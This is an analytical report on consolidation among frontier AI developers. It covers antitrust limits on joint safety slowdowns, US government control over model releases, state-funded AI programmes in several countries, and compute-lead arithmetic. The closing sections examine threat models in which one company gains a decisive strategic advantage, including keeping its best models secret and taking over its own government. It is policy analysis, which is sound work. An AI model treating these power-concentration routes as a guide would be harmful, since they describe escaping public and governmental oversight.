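Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* describes investigations by the FTC and the Justice Department into whether AI deals and collaborations broke the law. In 2024 and 2025, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection and that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. As of December 2026, neither inquiry was publicly known to have led to a case. The FTC's staff report on cloud partnerships did not judge whether the partnerships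 were legal.

Even a successful case might achieve little. A court can order a company to sell shares or cancel a licence, but it can't make 70 engineers return to their old employer. Noam Shazeer has already left Google, and Character.AI had largely given up building large models before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so undoing Google's deal with Character.AI now would not restore a competitor. Regulators therefore need to review hiring deals before they happen or very soon afterwards.

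### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Developers can also agree to stop competing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was still in the charter in March 2026, when Felstead analysed it in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

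Felstead, a legal researcher, notes that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or explain how anyone would judge its chances. Keeping the promise could also be illegal. A company may decide on its own to leave a market, but helping a competitor presumably requires the competitor's consent, and a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

If OpenAI kept its promise to assist a rival, the consolidation would be large. Had it used all its compute at the end of 2025 to support Anthropic, the HHI for the five largest American developers would have risen by about 1,100 points, to roughly 3,320. That rise is 11 times the increase that can make a merger presumptively illegal. OpenAI would also still owe Microsoft for the cloud services it had agreed to buy. The promise to assist a rival is vague and would be expensive to keep, so it is not good evidence of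 what OpenAI would do.

### The call to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development and improve safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Amodei asked the government to oversee talks between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

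Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They object only to a private agreement, not to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

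The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. However, Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks, which shows private contact but not an agreement about pace.

Companies that agree to a joint slowdown could face large damages. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a service, and a court finds that the slowdown made it worth 5% less for a year. Their loss is $240 million. US law triples that to $720 million, and any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount.

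### Whether a joint slowdown is a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But some are illegal per se, meaning the court won't consider any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a promise not to develop or release models looks very much like a limit on output.

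An agreement among AI developers to slow down might also fail under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could argue that the risks from AI are far greater and fall on the whole public, but they would be asking a judge to accept much the same reasoning.

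A joint slowdown also invites suspicion because it could be very profitable, even if the executives involved sincerely want it for safety. In Sutton's model, competition makes each firm spend all its profit on improving quality. If the firms agreed to halve that spending, each would keep half its profit, at least until newcomers arrived.

Supporters reply that no developer can safely slow down alone. The models of racing described earlier lead to a similar conclusion. In 2023 an open letter signed by tens of thousands of people asked all laboratories to pause for six months, but none did. Felstead thinks this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

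Critics also say that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading developers depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders stop for six months, a follower four months behind can overtake them, although it may slow near the frontier if it has been learning from their models. If the limit also applies to followers, the order could stay the same. Fixed costs would also weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A $50 million safety audit would cost less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but about 4% of everything Discovery Loop has raised. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require audits only at the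 top laboratories, so it would largely avoid this problem.

### The administration's objection and the bills in Congress

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson argued that new regulation would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that an exemption would then let those incumbents coordinate. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration later described the request as "moat-digging". Such an exemption would go further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

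In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would give AI laboratories limited protection when they coordinate on safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Neither measure is known to have become law by early December.

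Most competition experts seem to oppose an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a range of their views. Most contributors rejected an exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly, because the developers had shown that they don't put safety first.

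### Cooperating under existing law

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the antitrust debate suggests. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Another law applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released.

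The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in 2026 asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for specific guidance on AI safety, and the Mercatus Center wanted protection for joint safety testing and standards.

Sharing test results is much easier to defend under competition law than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In Felstead's comparison of several pause designs, stronger commitments carry more legal risk, unless the law requires the pause.

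| How the pause works | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Moderate | A court may still see one joint agreement |
| Developers promise each other to stop | High | A court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a set level of capability | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

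The features that would make a joint pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that the developers had an agreement. New guidelines could reassure companies that the federal agencies wouldn't sue, but wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. A law that set the pace of AI development would largely remove the antitrust risk, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

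## Have governments merged developers or added new ones?

By December 2026, no government had publicly merged its leading AI developers, and no government-run project had produced a frontier model. But the US government had gained a say in when American companies release their best models, and several other countries were funding their own developers, mostly by paying for chips.

These policies affect the number of independent developers in different ways.

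| What a government does | Effect on independent developers | Clearest example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merges developers | Fewer of them | None yet, though South Korea is considering a joint company |
| Directs private developers | The same number, each with less freedom | American control over releases since June 2026 |
| Funds new developers | Possibly more | South Korea's national contest |
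| Buys compute for many users | No change, unless somebody trains a frontier model on it | The European Union's "AI factories" |

### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Two American projects sound like the national effort that Aschenbrenner forecast, but neither merges any developers. The first is Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre plan, whose launch President Trump hosted at the White House in January 2025. The companies behind it planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years. The money was private, so the project strengthened OpenAI and left the other developers as they were.

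Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI, by executive order in November 2025, according to Maynard Nexsen's *White House Unveils Executive Order Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The department runs national laboratories with supercomputers and large scientific datasets, and it signed up OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its partners. That makes it more a customer of the frontier developers than a rival. The programme's budget is also in doubt because it relies on agencies whose own budgets had just been cut heavily, as the commentator binarybreakaway points out in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.

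### How Washington gained a say over releases

The change in American policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In May, Trump postponed a ceremony for an AI oversight order over concerns about the order. He signed a revised version less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

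The order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The access could last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created one without a supporting law, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt.

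Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. US export law can count giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, and Anthropic probably cut off Americans too because a company with millions of users can't easily check their nationality.

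Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had done no formal testing and had set no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Amazon apparently prompted the decision by reporting that users could get around the model's safeguards. If this account is right, one of Anthropic's main suppliers helped take the developer's best product off the market, even though Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a strong reason to want the company to do well.

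The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then OpenAI had faced the same problem. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The general release had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July.

Adam Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that a framework is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The Center is an advocacy group that frequently criticizes the administration, but OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that the government asked for the delay. Transformer also concluded that the administration had created a licensing regime and that the regime was bad.

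The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish its rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", which is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

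- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are to be in place. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

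Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would therefore not break any law, though it might still worry about what happened to Anthropic in June.

### Whether this is central direction

American officials can now delay a model's release, but there is no public sign that they decide what a company trains, which researchers work on it or who gets the chips. In June, Anthropic showed that a developer could train a model its government didn't want, but it was unable to bring the model to market for 19 days.

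Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a "more cautious, custodial stance". That seems a fair description, and a government taking this stance can restrain several companies without merging them.

A 30-day wait matters because followers are only about four months behind. If American leaders had to delay every model by a month while followers kept to their own timetable, the measured lag would fall to about three months. If followers mainly catch up by training on the leaders' outputs, the delay would slow them too, and the lag would stay at about four months. The rule also can't be applied evenly. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and depends on developers' cooperation, which Chinese laboratories have little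 reason to offer.

A delay affects customers more than the developer's own researchers, because the company can presumably keep using the model internally during the review. A longer review could therefore leave a leading developer's research advantage intact while outsiders see less of it.

Government direction could also lead to consolidation if it were used to favour one company. Conner warns that a president could approve one developer's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had not invested. The Defense Department has been in dispute with Anthropic since February and has tried to label it a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI signed a contract to supply classified systems. A developer that couldn't sell its best model for a year would have much less money for the next one. Nothing on that scale has happened, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in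 the quarter after its models became available again.

### Why China still has several developers

There is no public evidence that China has begun to nationalise its AI research, which *AI 2027* predicted would happen in mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Alibaba still train and sell competing models.

China's central government has acted mainly as a planner and investor. Since 2022 it has encouraged companies to build data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, and it wants to link centres with different owners into a national network. This would let developers share computing power and still train separate models. In January 2025 the government also set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), which can back many companies.

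Local governments are another reason for the variety. In March 2025, funds backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu AI, which is based in Beijing. Hangzhou was already home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cities compete to attract AI companies, and a city has little to gain from a merger that moves its local company elsewhere.

Several developers also have private funding. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba builds its own models and owns part of Moonshot. Because Alibaba has stakes in other developers, consolidation in China could come from a large company rather than from the state.

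The government could still change its mind, because pooling would help a Chinese developer catch up. If five equally large Chinese developers gave all their chips to one of them, it would have five times the compute. At the rates of progress assumed earlier for followers, its lag would eventually shrink by about five months. The gap with the best American models has averaged seven months since 2023. But the gain would come only once, and developers also use those chips to serve customers. Tighter American export controls would make pooling more attractive, since China would have to rely more on redistributing the chips it already has.

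### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea tried to create new developers through competition. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best. The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weakest in rounds until two were left (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). *전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니* (윤, 2026) puts the budget at 530 billion won, about $390 million.

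Four teams took part in the second evaluation in August 2026. 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* that their scores were very close.

| Basis of the score | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts' judgement | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users' judgement | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The start-up Motif Technologies was eliminated, although its model had the highest score on the best-known benchmark in the contest. On the Artificial Analysis index, Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. This was possible because coming first on benchmarks was worth at most four points more than coming last, while a team could lose up to 7.4 points to its rivals on the other two parts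 of the assessment.

The ministry explained that Motif's model was technically excellent but less useful in practice. It had also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model for the tests, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorising. Motif objected to the result, but the ministry rejected the objection. The contest may have dropped the candidate most able to get close to the frontier, but the result is easier to defend if the aim was AI that Korean businesses would use.

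As of December 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing. Each can use about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for the third round, which the ministry values at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. The round runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February 2027, according to 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*.

A team that loses the contest may keep building models. Naver Cloud, which had been eliminated, leads a group that won a separate government project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The contest has therefore kept more than two Korean developers going, although it has only two final places. None of their models is close to the leading American ones, and the science minister said in August that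 the evaluation system was lagging behind global standards.

### South Korea turns from competition to pooling

The Mythos announcement in April persuaded the ministry that a contest on this scale wouldn't be enough. It spent about two months consulting companies and experts, then planned a second, much larger programme to start in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data. Companies would have to match the public money.

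The ministry asked the companies in the contest whether it should give each of them more chips or put everything into one effort. They answered that competing at the frontier would require concentrating resources. Their answer is useful evidence because some of them would lose their place as a national champion if the ministry backed a single project. But the programme under discussion was also several times larger than the one they were in, so they had a strong incentive to encourage it.

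One option for South Korea's planned frontier AI project is a joint company owned by the state and the country's leading developers. No country has publicly considered anything closer to a government-organised merger. Single companies, groups of companies and specially created companies can all apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The ministry planned to invite bids once parliament passed the 2027 budget in December and to choose a winner as early as February.

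The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. The science minister told parliament in October that it dropped the plan because giving them so many chips would have looked like favouritism. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports that an opposition lawmaker had the same worry about a joint company. The lawmaker put the project's total funding, including private money, at 16 trillion won (nearly $12 billion), with about 5 trillion coming from the state. If ownership were proportional to funding, the state would own about 31% of the company, a larger share than Microsoft owns of OpenAI.

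The project's target is modest for the money involved. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that matching American companies would be unrealistic and that the aim was to come close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). A rough calculation supports his view. If each new GPU does the work of ten H100s, the project has 100,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the Korean project would have about a seventieth as much. At the rates assumed earlier, that means a lag of about 13 months. A Korean developer might have a shorter lag than this, as Chinese developers have.

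Running both of Korea's programmes could waste money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists. The contest's finalists would then lose their intended customers to a rival funded by the same government. The ministry replies that many industries need cheaper, specialised models.

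### Shared computing in Europe and national models elsewhere

The European Union has concentrated on providing computing power. Its AI factories, usually built around public supercomputers, offer computing time to start-ups and researchers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for larger sites, called gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. It compared them to a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together.

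People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two different ideas. One is a data centre that AI developers would share, much as scientists from many universities share CERN's equipment. The other, which some researchers want, is an institution with its own staff that would train models, making it a new developer. The European Commission's plan is much closer to the shared data centre. It would help a European company that lacked chips, but somebody would still have to found that company, hire the researchers and pay its other costs.

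India combines both approaches. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, rents out GPUs at subsidised prices and has given a few start-ups free or cheap computing to build Indian models. One start-up, Sarvam, got about 4,000 H100s for six months. Japan has paid part of its model developers' computing bills since 2024. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years on a large domestic model, built by a new company that SoftBank and others would set up. Like South Korea, Japan was moving from many small grants to a single large one.

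The Gulf states have more money to fund AI developers than most governments. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon models in 2023, and for a time they were among the best open-weight models in the world. They trailed GPT-4, and the institute did not keep up. Since then, the largest Gulf projects have been investments in American developers, such as those by MGX, or data centres for them, such as the campus that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners.

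### Public budgets and one developer's bills

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure. The table shows how long each programme's entire budget would have covered that spending. Most of the budgets span several years, and the dollar conversions are approximate.

| Programme | Total budget | Days of Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|
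| South Korea's contest | $0.39 billion | 4 |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 11 |
| South Korea's frontier project, public money only | $3.5 billion | 32 |
| Japan's reported plan for a domestic model | $6.4 billion | 58 |
| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | 75 |
| South Korea's frontier project with private money | $11.8 billion | 108 |
| European gigafactory fund | $21 billion | 192 |

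The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because much of Anthropic's bill goes to serving customers and a follower like Moonshot can spend far less than a leader. Several billion dollars could therefore be enough for one good follower. It is much less likely to be enough when split among five teams or dozens of research groups, which helps explain why South Korea changed course.

The budgets also stay fixed for years while the leading developers' costs rise. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that South Korea's first project also aimed to build a frontier model, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

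### New developers or new customers

The strongest candidate for a state-backed frontier developer is Zhipu AI. It came out of Tsinghua, a state university, and its investors include several local governments. By May 2026 its best model was close to the leading models. But Zhipu is a company with many private investors, and nobody can say whether it would have got that close without public money. No programme that a government designed and mostly paid for has reached the frontier. Falcon came nearest, at a time when approaching the frontier cost much less.

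Most of the public money goes to companies that already supply the rest of the industry. In South Korea's frontier project, 83% of the state's investment would be spent on Nvidia chips. This would add to demand for scarce hardware and slightly strengthen the most concentrated part of the industry. The Korean developer would have chips reserved for it, so no cloud provider that also builds AI could cut it off. It would instead depend on the American government, which can restrict exports of advanced chips.

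American policy has given other countries a reason to accept these costs. In July, a few weeks after Washington took Anthropic's models off the market, the Korean science ministry told the president that American limits on access had made a domestic model more important, according to *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026). The ministry was also preparing a free chatbot, built on Korean models, for the whole population. This would give local developers many users they might not win on quality. A government that controls its own companies' releases may therefore face more foreign competitors, though weaker ones.

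These new developers would be independent of Google and Microsoft but would depend on the governments that paid for them. A ministry that owns 31% of a company and provides most of its early chips could influence what the company trains, much as Microsoft once could with OpenAI. That dependence may not matter much when forecasting whether any one actor could overcome all the others, since neither the US nor China would control a Korean-run model. If the joint company goes ahead, it will reduce the number of separate developers in South Korea but may add one to those near the frontier worldwide.

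## How much consolidation would give one actor decisive power?

Consolidation could make AI expensive, and even leave businesses dependent on one supplier, long before it let anyone dominate the world. The argument for dispersed power fails at some point between these outcomes, when customers can no longer replace a developer that cuts them off. Pooling several developers' chips would probably put a merged project only a few months ahead of its rivals. To gain a much larger advantage, the project would have to do research far faster than everyone else or turn its lead into political power.

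### Prices, supply and domination

A developer has the power to set prices if it can charge well above its costs without losing most of its customers. It gains this power gradually as competitors disappear. In the simple version of Sutton's model, *N* identical developers charge *N*/(*N* − 1) times what it costs to answer a query. The table shows the resulting price for a query that costs half a cent to answer, and how much the other developers would have to expand if one stopped serving customers.

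| Equal developers | Price of a query | Extra capacity each of the others would need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 cents | 25% |
| 3 | 0.75 cents | 50% |
| 2 | 1 cent | 100% |
| 1 | No upper limit in the model | Nobody left to expand |

Going from five developers to two raises the price by 60%, so the developers keep more of the income from AI. But a million businesses could still run their own agents and choose their supplier. Those that could manage with a follower's older model would also pay less than the price in the table.

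A developer has decisive power over its customers if cutting them off would seriously harm them before they could replace it. A second developer is enough to protect a single customer that the first refuses to serve, but not if the first stops serving everybody, because the second would have to double its capacity while chips are scarce. The harm also grows as AI does more of the work. A law firm that loses a research tool is slower for a while, but one that has replaced most of its staff with agents may have to close. Governments can have this power too, as Washington showed when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

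This is where the argument for dispersed power fails, because it assumes that no supplier can cut off the rest.

A decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overcome everyone else combined, requires much more than market dominance. Market share is a poor guide to who might have it. A company could sell every AI model in the world and still have to obey a court, because only the state has police and soldiers. A company with few sales might be more dangerous if it kept a far stronger model for itself.

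### What pooled compute buys

Suppose a government merges five equal developers. The merged project has five times the compute that any one of them had. If a developer's compute grows *g*-fold a year, a similar developer outside the merger would reach the project's present level in

ln 5 / ln *g*

years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which makes the lead exactly one year.

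That figure is too high because methods also improve. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year for everyone, as assumed earlier for followers, the outsider's effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. The lead is then ln 5 / ln 50 years, or about five months.

| Yearly growth in compute | What has grown or might grow at that rate | Lead from compute alone | Lead if methods also improve tenfold a year |
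|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 12 months | 4.9 months |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 14 months | 5.2 months |
| 3.6× | Frontier training runs, if they stop getting longer | 15 months | 5.4 months |
| 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 21 months | 6.0 months |

The third row reflects a possible slowdown. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend on a training run has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Developers may reach that limit around 2027, though they could respond by using more chips. The last column hardly changes between rows, so the answer depends much more on methods than on the exact value of *g*.

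Real developers differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five largest American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Merging all five would therefore have put the combined project less than four months ahead of where OpenAI would have been alone. Chinese developers' average lag of seven months might have grown to about 11.

Merging only OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained them less than two months. OpenAI could have gained slightly more, about two months, by turning its customers away. About half of its compute served customers in 2025, and moving all of that to research would have doubled its research compute. Few companies could afford to turn customers away for long, but a government project might.

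### If research speeds up

The lead is five months if the merged project's methods improve no faster than anyone else's. That assumption is reasonable if research depends mainly on good ideas, because ideas spread and five times as many chips don't produce five times as many ideas. But if research depends mainly on experiments, the project can run five times as many. Suppose this lets it do two years' research in one, so its methods improve a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, and it keeps them secret. The table shows how long an outsider would need, at its own pace, to reach the project's current level, assuming everyone's compute grows fivefold a year.

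| How methods improve each year | Outsider's wait just after the merger | Outsider's wait a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold for everyone | 5 months | 5 months |
| A hundredfold for everyone | 3 months | 3 months |
| A hundredfold for the project, tenfold for others | 5 months | 12 months |
| A thousandfold for the project, tenfold for others | 5 months | 19 months |

As with followers, a general speed-up shortens the lead, and only one that the project keeps to itself lengthens it.

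Economists disagree about how much experiments limit research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite answers with two models. In its baseline model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in that model extra labour achieves very little without extra compute. The paper warns that its data are limited.

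If automated researchers can make up for scarce chips, the first developer to automate its research might pull far ahead without buying another company. If they can't, such a lead is less likely, but whoever has the most chips can do the most research, so combining companies' chips would help more. Evidence that the need to run experiments limits AI research is therefore reassuring about a single company but less reassuring about a national project.

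Other shortages could slow the project too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to human labour and the compute needed to run AI researchers and train new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Better AI does more work on each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing else could happen meanwhile, even instantaneous AI could make research only ten times faster.

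### Models that only their developers can use

Power can also become more concentrated while the number of developers stays the same, if they stop selling their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

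Such a gap separates the leading developers from everyone else, but not necessarily from each other, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models they haven't released. If progress is fiftyfold a year, a six-month delay leaves the public with a model equivalent to one trained on a seventh of the compute. A delay that seems harmless today could matter much more later if progress speeds up. If methods improved a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the fraction would fall to about one twenty-second.

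The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't quantify the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Developers can also release a model to only a few chosen customers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. This was probably safer than an immediate public release, but it meant that one company decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. The selected organisations had only a short head start, because Anthropic put a model of the same class, with added safeguards, on general sale in June.

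Mills also describes how companies might withhold a model and still earn revenue from it, by selling scientific or business products built with it. A drug company might then buy a finished molecule instead of the AI that designed it. Customers would no longer have AI comparable to the developer's. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

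### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Secret models matter for the argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual and spread across many developers. Many people expect such an advantage only if one AI improves explosively while the rest of the world stands still.

Kokotajlo started from the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. A company could build such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use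 everyone's public discoveries and hide its own. Spies wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated a more than 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the original argument, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If its rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. The lead it needs for a decisive advantage also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, so it still has only a tenth of what it needs.

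A company can keep its lead in time if all its progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, however, those ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

The correction greatly weakens the argument if developers keep publishing, selling and copying as much as they do now, but less so if the leaders keep their models and methods to themselves. Kokotajlo still guessed that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company decisive power. That can't be a general rule, because three companies could each do 30%, and they couldn't all overcome everyone else.

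### How a lead could become political power

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over its government instead of fighting it.

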